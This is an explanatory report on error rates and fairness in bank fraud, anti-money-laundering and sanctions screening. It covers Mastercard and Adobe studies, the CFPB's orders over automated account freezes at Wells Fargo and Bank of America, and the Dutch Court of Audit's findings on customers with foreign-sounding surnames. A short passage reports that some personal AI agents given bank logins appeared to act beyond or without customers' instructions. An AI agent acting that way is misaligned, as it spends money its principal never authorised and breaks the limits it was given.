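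A more direct test is to train a second model to guess gender from the remaining features. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) did this with simulated spending data that Mastercard had provided for studying predictions of future spending, not fraud. The model guessed a customer's sex correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for always guessing the larger group. For age, divided at 40, it was right 72.1% of the time, no better than always guessing the larger group. The report calls these "strong dependencies", but the link appears weak for sex and almost absent for age.

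The Alan Turing Institute also found preliminary evidence that giving a model the protected characteristic can make the quality of its predictions more equal across groups. One of Pombal and colleagues' experiments with invented groups suggested the same.

### Counting people as well as payments

Kamalaruban and colleagues compared error rates per payment but recommend that auditors also look at what happens to each cardholder, for example over their last 100 payments. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each make 100 honest payments, and the model wrongly flags 1% of payments in both groups. If the women's flags fall at random while the men's all fall on the same 100 people, far more women than men will be wrongly flagged at least once.

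| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False positives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FPR per payment | 1% | 1% |
| People with at least one false positive | About 630 | 100 |
| False positives per affected person | About 1.6 | 10 |

An audit that compares error rates per payment finds no difference between women and men. Far more women than men have a payment wrongly flagged, but the 100 men are affected much more severely and may well stop using the card.

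An audit's results can also depend on whether it averages over payments or over customers, because some people pay by card more often. If one customer makes 900 honest payments with an FPR of 0.5% and another makes 100 with an FPR of 5%, their combined FPR per payment is 0.95%, but the average of their individual rates is 2.75%. The per-payment figure mostly reflects the customer who pays more often, so an audit that uses it could miss a problem that affects people who rarely use their cards.

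It can also be unclear what counts as one person, because several people may share an account and one person may have several cards. The audit's IBMCard data contain 6,139 "cardholders" across the training, validation and test sets, but the simulation has only 2,000 people, so these "cardholders" are probably cards. If so, the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the customer is buying, which a simple count of false positives does not reflect. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that wrongly flagging a payment for essential goods can do immediate harm, while a declined luxury purchase is usually just inconvenient.

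### Studies since the audit

Recent studies have added little evidence on error rates by gender or ethnicity in real card payments. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses Sparkov and IEEE-CIS, a public set of anonymised payments. It warns that error rates may differ between groups of customers but doesn't measure whether they do.

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) uses postcodes in the IEEE-CIS data to estimate cardholders' race or ethnicity. It compares how strongly the ten most important features influence the model's scores in each group, and finds no statistically significant differences. But a feature can have the same influence in two groups and still cause more mistakes in one of them. For example, a network of linked accounts might usually mean organised fraud in one group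 and relatives sharing a device in another.

Estimating people's groups also hides differences. Suppose a model's FPR is 2% in one group and 1% in another of the same size, and the auditor assigns people to the right group 60% of the time. If the assignment errors are unrelated to who gets flagged, the measured FPRs will be 1.6% and 1.4%. The auditor would then see a ratio of the lower FPR to the higher of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

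Kamalaruban and colleagues say that privacy concerns and regulation make better demographic data harder to get. Differences by country are easier to study because companies often already have country data.

### Differences between countries at Adobe

M Y and colleagues used separate thresholds to narrow the gaps between countries in an Adobe model's error rates. They also tried setting thresholds by currency, which evened out the results by country as well, because currency and country are so closely related.

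The fraud rate itself varied considerably between countries, and the researchers suggest this may be due to differences in how severely the law punishes online fraud. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which compares customers from different continents in a simulator based on real card payments, argues that fairness measures for fraud detection must account for such differences.

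M Y and colleagues compared their method with an older one, equalised odds, which is meant to give two groups the same false positive rate and recall. They tested both on the countries with the most and the fewest payments, labelled 6 and 22, comparing each with all the other countries.

| Comparison | Method | FPRs of the two groups | FNRs of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 6 and the rest | Threshold for each country | 0.10% and 0.09% | 34.9% and 24.6% |
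| Country 6 and the rest | Equalised odds | 1.0% and 0.9% | 30.6% and 28.2% |
| Country 22 and the rest | Threshold for each country | 0.07% and 0.08% | 20.2% and 13.0% |
| Country 22 and the rest | Equalised odds | 1.9% and 2.1% | 17.4% and 11.3% |

When each country has its own threshold, the FPRs are close, but the share of fraud missed still differs by about 10 percentage points in the first comparison and 7 in the second. The FPR differences would exceed 0.05 after normalisation, but they may be meaningless. If country 22 had only 10,000 payments, the minimum for any country in the data, an FPR of 0.07% or 0.08% would mean seven or eight false positives.

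Equalised odds wrongly flagged about ten times as many honest payments as the Adobe researchers' method in the first comparison and more than 25 times as many in the second, while missing only slightly less fraud overall. The researchers describe the two methods' results as similar, but they also consider it much more costly to decline a genuine customer than to accept a fraudster. By that standard, their method did far better. Comparing only the gaps between groups would not have shown this.

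### Fraud products brought to Latin America

The Adobe results don't explain why a model might work badly in a particular country. *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America* (Moritz and Kennedy, 2025) looks for reasons through interviews with 18 practitioners who had worked on fraud detection products. Kennedy works at Mastercard, which sponsored the research, and Moritz carried it out during a placement there. This gave them unusual access, but the company also had an interest in how the study presented its products.

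They studied two products that the company had designed and trained mainly on North American payment patterns. One checks customers' identities using details such as their device, address and phone number. The other scores card payments as they happen.

An interviewee said the identity product gave Brazilian internet addresses higher risk scores, even when the customer had used the same address many times, because fraud is more common in Brazil. The company built one global model instead of regional ones. When it launched the product in Latin America, the model rated nearly all of the region's internet addresses as high-risk. The company soon fixed this.

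Moritz and Kennedy give no error rates, so their study can't show how many honest customers the products wrongly stopped. However, the flag rate in the launch incident suggests that many flags were wrong. They cite an estimate that 3.7% of online orders in Latin America are fraudulent. At that fraud rate, if a model flagged every order, more than 96% of its flags would be wrong.

A different problem was that the product often had no information about poorer customers. One interviewee described a client in Fortaleza, Brazil, whose customers often had no regular email address, had misspelled names in their records, and kept changing the SIM cards in their prepaid phones. The product could find only 5% of them in its data, which mostly covered wealthier people who used digital services more.

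The company's own accuracy figures were good, but clients complained that the products didn't work well in Brazil. Moritz and Kennedy found that clients in the region often supplied incomplete records of which cases were fraud. Without complete records, the company couldn't properly measure its mistakes or retrain its models on local behaviour. The interviews suggest that it often updated the payment model only after clients noticed a drop in performance.

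### Why models flag unfamiliar behaviour

A classifier learns from past cases which behaviour is suspicious, but the same behaviour can carry a different risk of fraud in another country. Suppose a company trains a model on American cards. The data include 1,000 payments from Brazilian internet addresses, 50 of them fraudulent, so the model learns that such payments have a 5% risk of fraud. The company then sells the model to a Brazilian bank, whose customers make 100,000 payments from Brazilian addresses, only 0.5% of them fraudulent. If the model still assigns each payment a 5% risk and the bank's threshold is 4%, it will flag them all, including 99,500 honest ones.

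A Brazilian address was a useful warning sign on an American card because it was unusual for the cardholder. It is much weaker evidence of fraud when the customer lives in Brazil. Features that compare a payment with the customer's own history can correct for this, but they don't help with new customers or with people whose phone numbers and addresses keep changing.

A new kind of behaviour can cause the same problem in a bank's home market. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that customers of major US banks were giving AI agents their login details so the agents could use their accounts for them. Many banks couldn't tell whether an agent was following the customer's instructions. An agent's login may look much like an account takeover to a fraud classifier trained on human customers, since something other than the customer is using the password.

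Several banks responded by restricting outside agents instead of trying to judge each case. Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking these agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that Royal Bank of Canada also blocked them from its online banking.

The banks have reason to be cautious, because most require customers to log in themselves and some agents appeared to act without the user's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised. An agent's login can therefore break the bank's rules without being fraud, and a customer who willingly gave an agent access may still not want a payment it makes.

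A bank that recorded every blocked agent as an attempted theft would mislabel those that were only paying a customer's bills. The bank could label them more accurately by asking customers both whether they gave the agent their password and what they told it to do.

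## Account freezes by automated filters at Wells Fargo and Bank of America

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the bank does next and how quickly it corrects the mistake. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalised Wells Fargo and Bank of America for freezing accounts that automated filters had marked as suspicious. Wells Fargo's freezes affected more than a million customers. Bank of America froze the accounts of people who were receiving unemployment benefits during the pandemic and had just reported money missing. Both banks accepted the regulator's orders without admitting or denying the findings.

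### Wells Fargo's freezes after suspicious deposits

In a typical deposit fraud, someone pays in a bad cheque and withdraws the money before the cheque bounces. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Wells Fargo, the bank's system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. From at least 2011 until October 2016, if the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it usually froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. On average, customers had no access to their money for at least two weeks, until Wells Fargo closed the accounts and returned the balance.

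Wells Fargo could have used an item-level hold, which stops the customer from withdrawing the suspect deposit but leaves the rest of the account available. A customer with $2,000 in wages and a suspicious $300 deposit could still spend the $2,000. The bank later switched to such holds where they were enough to prevent further fraud, and the CFPB's order made this a requirement. A hold on one deposit does little if a thief controls the account, so the order still allows the bank to block all withdrawals when that is reasonable.

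Wells Fargo agreed to pay affected customers more than $160 million, with at least $150 for each customer or group of joint owners. For a two-week freeze, the minimum is about $11 a day. The CFPB issued the order six years after the freezes ended. The bank also paid a $1.7 billion penalty for the freezes and for violations involving car loans, mortgages and fees. The CFPB did not give a separate amount for the freezes.

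The CFPB called the filter "faulty" in its press release, but the order gives no error rate. Some of the million customers had probably paid in bad deposits, including some who were victims, such as people who had sold something and received a forged cheque. The CFPB's legal finding was that the freezes caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid, and that this harm was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The $150 minimum applies whether or not the deposit was genuine.

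### How Bank of America's filter replaced investigation

Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. When a cardholder reports an unauthorised withdrawal, US law gives the bank ten business days to investigate and report the result. The bank can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the missing money. It also has the burden of proving that the cardholder authorised the withdrawal.

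The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Bank of America describes how the bank investigated claims before it began filtering them automatically. Staff could compare where a withdrawal was made with the cardholder's home and usual transactions, look at footage from the bank's cash machines, or contact the cardholder. Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank began running them through a filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one indicator, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

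A lawsuit by California cardholders concerns only the first indicator. In its *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California explains that any disputed cash machine withdrawal met this indicator. The bank therefore denied every such claim, and its false positive rate among these claims was 100%.

The bank's defence is that it faced fraud on an unprecedented scale. California's state auditor estimated nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims as of January 2021, and an impostor who had obtained a card could also falsely report a theft. The amount of fraud affects how often the denials were right, but it can't lower the false positive rate of a rule that denies everyone. Suppose 10,000 people dispute cash machine withdrawals and 8,000 of them are lying. A filter that denies every claim is right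 80% of the time, but all 2,000 honest people lose their claims. To do better, the bank would have to check evidence that helps separate honest claims from false ones, such as camera footage, but it had stopped doing that for the claims the filter caught.

Many claims were likely to be honest. The California cards initially had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier for thieves to copy than a chip, and the court describes the theft of tens of millions of dollars from cardholders' accounts.

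The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank had denied using the filter alone. Under the order's definitions, the bank had wrongly denied the people who filed them. The CFPB did not publish how many claims the filter processed or correctly rejected, so the filter's overall false positive rate and precision are unknown.

The bank also applied the filter to old claims, reversing refunds on more than 11,000 claims from California cardholders that it had already investigated and paid. In each case, the filter's result contradicted the earlier investigation, and the bank relied on the filter without investigating again. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for cardholders who asked it to reconsider.

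### What happened to cardholders

A person with a frozen card could not use the benefits already on it, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into the account. The CFPB found that freezes lasted for weeks and sometimes months. Some cardholders then paid late fees and interest on other accounts, or missed phone and utility bills. Some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. Losing phone service would also have made it harder to recover the money, because California cardholders could report a theft only by phone, not online or at a branch.

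Cardholders often didn't know what had happened. In its standard denial letter, the bank wrote that it suspected fraud and offered to reopen the claim if the cardholder asked. In California, the letter didn't mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, but it never told some cardholders about the freeze.

People who called for help spent hours a day on the phone. From September to December 2020, callers waited more than an hour on average to reach the only department that could take theft reports. Some agents wrongly told callers that California's benefits agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), had ordered the freeze.

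The bank generally required Californians to prove their identity to the EDD before it would unfreeze their accounts. That July, the agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank had met with the EDD dozens of times that summer but had not told the agency that it planned to use the filter and freeze accounts. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions to the identity requirement only for cardholders whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through an elected representative, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

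Wells Fargo customers got their money back but lost their accounts. They would have had to find another bank and redirect their wages and bill payments to it. The CFPB did not report how many had trouble opening a new account. Many US banks check shared records of closed accounts, so a closure over suspected fraud could lead other banks to refuse the same person.

### Reducing the harm without changing the error rate

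A bank can reduce this harm by making fewer mistakes, restricting less money or correcting its mistakes faster. In this invented example, the bank wrongly flags $300 deposits by honest customers who each have another $2,000 in their accounts. The last column is the number of customers times the money each one can't use times the number of days they can't use it.

| Policy | Customers wrongly flagged | Money each can't use | Days | Total dollar-days |
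|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | 1,000 | $2,300 | 14 | 32.2 million |
| Full freeze with half as many mistakes | 500 | $2,300 | 14 | 16.1 million |
| Full freeze with a faster review | 1,000 | $2,300 | 2 | 4.6 million |
| Hold on the deposit only | 1,000 | $300 | 14 | 4.2 million |

Halving the number of mistakes helps much less than either of the other changes, and it may also be harder to do. The table understates the benefit of a narrow hold, because losing access to the last $300 in an account is usually worse than losing access to the first $300. A freeze that starts on a random day has about a 47% chance of covering a monthly rent due date if it lasts 14 days, but only about a 7% chance if it lasts two.

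In March 2021, Bank of America kept the same filter but began blocking flagged cards instead of freezing the accounts. A block also stopped all transactions, but cardholders could lift it by proving their identity directly to the bank. The bank continued to deny claims based on the filter alone until 8 June, when a preliminary injunction took effect. The change therefore gave honest cardholders a better chance of recovering the money left on their cards, but not the money they had reported stolen.

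Bank of America had a stronger case than Wells Fargo for restricting whole accounts, because an impostor might have been using the card. But that risk was also a reason to check identities quickly. If the bank had offered direct verification from the start, it could have kept impostors out without making honest cardholders depend on an agency that answered almost none of its calls.

### Who was exposed to the freezes

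The CFPB did not measure error rates by race, age or income in either order. It based both orders on rules that protect all consumers, mainly the ban on unfair practices, rather than on discrimination law, so it did not need to show that one group fared worse than another.

The people affected at Bank of America were all receiving unemployment benefits, and many probably had little else to live on. The CFPB describes the filter only in connection with the benefit cards and gives no figures for how the bank handled other customers' theft claims, so it is unclear how much worse the bank treated people on benefits.

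The first indicator flagged every disputed cash machine withdrawal, so the false positive rate for those claims must have been the same for every race and age group. One group could still have had more wrongful denials in total, for instance if thieves copied its members' cards more often or its members withdrew more cash.

Groups may also have differed in how long it took them to regain access. A cardholder who knew a lawyer or could spend all day on the phone had a better chance of regaining access quickly than one who struggled with English or was caring for small children. If a bank wrongly froze the accounts of 1,000 people in each of two equally large groups, for an average of 10 days in one and 40 in the other, an audit of error rates would show no difference. Yet the second group would have spent a combined 30,000 more days without its money.

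The CFPB required Bank of America to record each wrongly denied cardholder's name and address, and how long their account stayed frozen or blocked. An auditor could use the addresses to compare the length of freezes in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, although an address is weak evidence of an individual's income. The order does not require the bank to record race or age.

Even less is known about the Wells Fargo customers. People paid by cheque may have been more exposed to freezes than those paid electronically, but the order contains no evidence on this.

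### Bank of America's penalties and redress

On the same day, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. The OCC (2022) also found failings in how the bank managed the risks of the card program, and ordered it to compensate people for losses caused by wrongful freezes and late refunds. Payments under the OCC's order also counted towards the compensation that the CFPB required.

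*Bank of America, N.A* (2022), the CFPB's summary of the case, puts the total financial harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank had to repay stolen money that it had wrongly refused to refund and pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze. Cardholders who could prove larger losses could ask an independent administrator for more. This option matches compensation to the real harm more closely than a flat payment does, since an eviction costs far more than a late fee, but people who had kept no records would find it harder to claim.

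The CFPB also banned the bank from denying a claim or freezing an account on these cards solely because of an automated filter. The bank can use a filter to decide which claims to investigate first, but it must consider other relevant information before rejecting one. It must also let California cardholders try to verify their identity at a branch.

### What has happened since

Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January that the order had ended, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* confirmed this from the CFPB's website. The order would otherwise have expired in December 2025 at the latest. It no longer requires the bank to choose the narrower hold, but the general ban on unfair practices still applies.

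The OCC ended its Bank of America order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). RegReport's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) also lists the termination. This does not necessarily mean the bank fixed everything, because the OCC ends an order not only when a bank has fully complied, but also when the unmet parts have become outdated or the agency has moved them into a new order (OCC, 2026).

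The CFPB's own order against Bank of America runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, and the agency's website showed no termination in June 2026. In September 2025 the CFPB (2025) ended a similar order early, over unemployment cards issued by U.S. Bank, after the bank had paid a $15 million penalty and made its redress payments. The agency has also pulled back from cases about too little fraud protection. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a campaign group's list, includes a lawsuit, dropped in March 2025, that accused Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase of failing to stop fraud on the payment network Zelle.

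The California cardholders' lawsuit continues on behalf of more than 100,000 people. In June 2026 Bank of America asked the court to stop treating it as a class action. The bank argued that new evidence of benefits fraud had made a joint trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). If the court had to separate honest cardholders from impostors one by one, it would be doing much the same work the bank called unmanageable in 2020.

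On 18 August the court refused to decide the main claims in the bank's favour without a trial. Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), written by one of the cardholders' law firms, quotes the judge as finding "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression. The cardholders can therefore seek punitive damages at trial, but the court has not found that the bank did act this way.

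## Dutch banks and customers with foreign-sounding names

The Dutch evidence on unequal flagging comes mainly from checks for money laundering and sanctions breaches, not fraud detection. It is still relevant to fraud detection because banks monitor the same payments for all three, and there is little other official evidence about which customers banks flag.

In March 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit published figures on the reports that banks file about suspected money laundering. Of the reports it checked, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, although only about 28% of the population has a migration background. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (roughly, "Large consequences, unknown returns"), the court's audit, treats this as an indication of discrimination, not proof. The figures can't show whether banks are wrong more often when they report people with foreign-sounding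 surnames, only that they report them more often.

### How the auditors reached 61.8%

Dutch banks must report unusual transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), a government agency that decides which ones are suspicious enough to pass on to investigators. Some reports are required by a fixed rule, such as when an amount exceeds a set limit. Banks file others because they judge a transaction to be unusual, and the auditors sampled these.

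The auditors drew 1,015 reports that eight banks had filed in 2023, with more coming from the larger banks. About 570 were about suspected money laundering, and the auditors checked the surnames in 217 of those. Of the 217, 134 were about people with foreign-sounding names and 83 were about others. The description of the method covers how the auditors drew the 1,015 reports, but not how they picked the 217 or decided which names sounded foreign.

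Another 36% of the sample concerned fraud. Most of those reports were about the victim rather than the fraudster, and the surname count excludes them.

For comparison, the Court of Audit uses national statistics. Of the Dutch population, 16.2% were born abroad, 5.3% have two parents born abroad and 6.3% have one, which adds up to 27.8%. If that were also the share of people with foreign-sounding names, their reporting rate relative to everyone else's would be:

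**(61.8 / 27.8) / (38.2 / 72.2) = 4.2**

Banks would then be reporting people with foreign-sounding names about four times as often as other people. With only 217 reports, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 5.6, even if the auditors picked the reports at random.

The population share adds more uncertainty because it is based on migration background rather than surnames. Someone with a Dutch father and a Moroccan mother may well be called De Vries. Leaving out everyone with only one parent born abroad lowers the share to 21.5% and raises the relative rate to 5.9. But the grandchildren of migrants, who often have foreign-sounding names, don't count towards the 27.8%. If 35% of people had such names, the relative rate would be 3.0.

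The comparison also assumes that the eight banks' customers resemble the whole population. It counts reports rather than people, and a bank can file several reports about the same customer, so a few heavily monitored people could account for part of the difference.

### Possible explanations for the difference

The names in the reports came mainly from the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The auditors suggest two reasons why banks might report such people more often without discriminating. First, banks have to take account of sanctions and of a list of high-risk countries from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Payments to and from those countries attract more attention, and people with family there are more likely to make them. Second, some crimes involve migrants more often. In labour exploitation, for example, a suspicious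 account may belong to a migrant worker who is the victim.

The customer's line of work might also explain part of the difference. Foreign-sounding names were especially common in reports about people who worked in health care, transport, car dealing or prostitution, and less common in reports about crypto trading. If many car dealers have a migration background, a rule that singles out car dealers for closer checks will flag more people with foreign-sounding names. The bank would still have to justify that rule.

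The auditors accept that the country lists explain some of the difference but could not tell whether they explain all of it. They did not investigate the banks, so they acknowledge that they don't know what criteria the banks use. They spoke to five banks, but only in confidence and for background.

The FIU's database is a state secret, so the audit illustrates the reports with invented cases based on real ones. In one, a customer receives €153 from relatives in 14 small payments and says the money is for her sister's operation in Iraq. When the bank sees no transfer to Iraq and she stops answering its questions, it closes her account and reports her. In another, a customer deposits €19,000 in cash and says it came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that such gifts are customary in the customer's culture but reports the deposits because it can't rule out money laundering.

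Both examples show how little evidence a report may need, though neither shows whether the customer was honest. Dutch law requires banks to report "unusual" transactions, while most EU countries require reports only of "suspicious" ones.

### The same flag rates with different error rates

Suppose the eight banks had a million customers in total, 278,000 with foreign-sounding names and 722,000 without, and reported 1,000 of them in the proportions the audit found. Both invented sets of outcomes below are consistent with those reports.

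| | Set 1, foreign-sounding names | Set 1, other names | Set 2, foreign-sounding names | Set 2, other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 278,000 | 722,000 | 278,000 | 722,000 |
| Customers reported | 618 | 382 | 618 | 382 |
| Flag rate | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.22% | 0.05% |
| Money launderers | 1,014 | 186 | 222 | 578 |
| Launderers reported | 507 | 93 | 111 | 289 |
| Honest customers reported | 111 | 289 | 507 | 93 |
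| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Precision | 82% | 24% | 18% | 76% |

In the first set, honest customers are equally likely to be reported whatever their name. In the second, money laundering is equally common in both groups, but an honest customer with a foreign-sounding name is about 14 times as likely to be reported as an honest customer without one. Banks catch half of the launderers in every column.

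Equal false positive rates would require a large difference in actual crime. If honest people in both groups were equally likely to be reported, all of the extra reports would have to concern real launderers. Banks would then have to catch at least 4.2 times as many launderers per customer among people with foreign-sounding names as in the other group. In the first set, the ratio is 14. The audit contains no evidence for or against such a difference.

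Telling the two sets apart would require knowing how many reports in each group were right. The auditors recorded whether the FIU later declared each transaction suspicious, but the audit doesn't compare those results by surname. If the FIU confirmed a much smaller share of the reports about people with foreign-sounding names, that would suggest banks were reporting them on weaker evidence.

Even that comparison could mislead, because a report that nobody has opened would count as unconfirmed even if the customer was a launderer. The FIU doesn't know which reports its staff have never opened, and it concentrates on the biggest risks and its partners' priorities. A fairer test would be to investigate a random sample of reports from each group equally thoroughly.

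The reports also cover only the last stage of a bank's checks. A bank first questions the customer and files nothing if the answers satisfy it, so the auditors didn't see those cases. Suppose a bank questions 1,000 people with foreign-sounding names and reports 100 of them, and questions 100 other people and reports 50. It would have reported twice as many people in the first group but questioned ten times as many. The surname count could therefore understate the difference in who gets questioned, or overstate it if the bank clears a smaller share of people with foreign-sounding names.

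### Name matching in sanctions checks

In sanctions screening, unequal flag rates are much stronger evidence of unequal errors. A bank compares the names of its customers, and of the people they pay, with lists of people and organisations it may not deal with. Screening systems look for near matches as well as exact ones, because an Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in Latin letters and an exact comparison would miss many of those listed.

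A simple way to compare two names is to count the letters that must change to turn one into the other, then divide by the length of the longer name. "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" differ by one letter out of eight, so they are 87.5% similar. "Jansen" and "Janssen" differ by one out of seven, so they are 85.7% similar. With a threshold of 85%, both pairs count as matches. The method treats the Dutch and Arabic names alike, but a customer called Jansen is flagged only if the list includes a similar name, such as Janssen. If a list mostly names people from a few regions, honest customers with names from those regions will get most of the false matches.

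Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers with names from regions that are common on the list, and 2% of them match an entry. Of its other 90,000 customers, 0.05% match. None of the 100,000 is actually on the list.

| | Names common on the list | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| False matches | 200 | 45 |
| FPR | 2% | 0.05% |
| False matches left after comparing birth years | 5 | About 1 |

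Neither group contains anyone on the list, so every match is a false positive and the flag rate equals the false positive rate. The first group's rate is 40 times the second's. One or two real matches in the first group would hardly change this result. In money laundering detection, by contrast, real offenders might account for a large share of the flags.

The last row assumes that one in 40 falsely matched customers shares a birth year with the person on the list. Comparing birth years removes almost all of the false matches but leaves the ratio between the groups at about 40, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would miss the improvement. When a customer pays someone at another bank, the customer's bank usually doesn't know the recipient's date of birth. It can still record that it has cleared the recipient, so that the next payment to the same person doesn't trigger the same questions.

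The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), tested screening systems at 59 financial institutions in 2025, including 21 banks. According to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026*, the systems at banks and payment institutions had become clearly more effective since 2022, and 15 of the 59 institutions were making repairs. DNB did not report false match rates by type of name. If its test data included fictitious honest customers with Dutch, Arabic and Slavic names, it could measure those rates without asking real customers about their background.

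### Complaints from mosques, churches and ING customers

The Court of Audit also asked three kinds of customer about their experience of money-laundering checks. Among 149 owners of restaurants, hotels and similar businesses, 70% said their bank had never checked them, although the sector handles a lot of cash and has a higher risk of money laundering. Of 75 former politicians and senior judges, 90% said their bank had checked them. The law requires extra checks on people in such positions and their families.

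These percentages aren't directly comparable. The auditors themselves approached the business owners, while the politicians and judges chose whether to respond, and people who have had trouble with their bank are more likely to do so.

Too few individual churches and mosques answered the questionnaire, so the auditors relied on interviews with umbrella organisations. Catholic and Protestant churches said their serious problems were mostly in the past. Mosques said banks still often questioned them, including about payments within the Netherlands that had nothing to do with cash collections. Churches founded by migrants had trouble even opening accounts. In one of the audit's composite examples, a mosque run by volunteers misses the deadline for answering its bank's letter. The bank blocks the account for a month, and the board members pay the staff with their own money.

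Banks' questions about domestic payments are important because a list of high-risk countries can't easily explain them. The auditors regard the difference between mosques and the established churches as a second indication of discrimination, but their evidence for it is what the organisations said, not the banks' records. Catholic and Protestant representatives also said that good contacts at the banks helped them solve problems, so some of the difference may be in how quickly a bank accepts an explanation rather than how often it asks for one.

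Some customers have taken complaints to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination cases. In 2024 it issued rulings on cases involving ING, one of the country's largest banks. One concerned a transfer of €100. Such a small payment is weak evidence of money laundering, although sanctions can apply to a payment of any size. ING apologised in 2025. The institute's rulings aren't legally binding. Each one deals with how a bank treated a particular customer, so the rulings can't show how often ING wrongly flagged one group compared with another.

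### Whether unequal checks need evidence that they work

The Court of Audit accepts that risk-based checks will treat groups differently. Dutch law allows indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, if the rule serves a legitimate aim. The auditors argue that unequal checks could be justified if banks based them on real risks and could show that they worked. Nobody has shown that they work, so the justification is incomplete.

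Prevention is particularly hard to measure. A bank that rarely expels criminals may be good at keeping them out, or it may not be looking for them. The figures on detection are also unreliable. The FIU groups reports into files, labels each file with a crime, and counts every report in the file under that crime. By its published figures, money laundering accounted for 33% of suspicious transactions in some years and 67% in others.

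The quality of the reports also varied widely. The auditors scored them from 1 to 6 on points such as whether the bank explained why the transaction was unusual, and the averages for five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. One big bank sometimes filed many reports within a few days. These scored much lower because they used standard wording with no real explanation. There were signs that such bursts came from deadlines agreed with DNB, in which case their timing had little to do with customers' behaviour.

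The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, rejects the idea that the system is ineffective. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written answers to the lower house of parliament, he points out that the auditors found too little evidence that the checks work, not that the checks fail. He also cites a favourable FATF evaluation of how the Netherlands fights money laundering.

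He is right about that difference, but a good overall result would not justify unequal checks either. In both of the invented sets above, banks report half of all launderers. Both sets would therefore get the same rating in an evaluation of the whole system, although in one of them honest people with foreign-sounding names are 14 times as likely to be reported. To justify the unequal checks, banks would need evidence about the rules that cause them. For a rule about transfers to a certain country, they would need to show how many launderers and how many honest customers it flags, and whether a narrower rule would flag nearly as many launderers.

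The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If customers have to prove that the checks are unjustified, they will usually fail, because only the banks have the records. If banks have to prove that each rule works, they may have to drop some useful rules because so few reports lead to a known outcome. Random audits would produce better evidence, but banks would have to question more innocent customers.

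### The banks' reply that the law compels them

According to a government memo that the Court of Audit quotes, mosque boards said banks had told them that they were willing to have mosques as customers, but that laws such as the Dutch anti-money-laundering act stood in the way. Some banks similarly told DNB that sanctions law left them little room to change their policies.

The argument is stronger for sanctions than for money laundering. Even if most matches are false, a bank can't ignore a sanctions list. In *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), a survey of how banks and payment providers try to prevent discrimination, the Dutch central bank (DNB) agrees that sanctions law leaves less room to adjust checks to the risk. Banks can still decide how similar two names must be to count as a match, what other details to compare and how quickly to clear a false match. The government is revising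 the sanctions law.

The anti-money-laundering act sets out what a bank's investigation must achieve but largely leaves the method to the bank. DNB found that some banks wrongly assumed that excluding customers under the act could never be discriminatory. The act doesn't require banks to exclude whole sectors, and DNB considers such exclusions undesirable. Heinen told parliament that banks sometimes ask questions the act doesn't require, such as how long a customer has lived in the Netherlands and in which neighbourhood. The answers could easily act as proxies for a migration background.

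Banks have reason to be cautious, however. ING settled with prosecutors in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021, each for hundreds of millions of euros, over serious failures to prevent money laundering. Six of the eight banks in the audit were under orders from DNB to repair their controls. DNB acknowledges that its supervision contributed to banks' reluctance to take risks.

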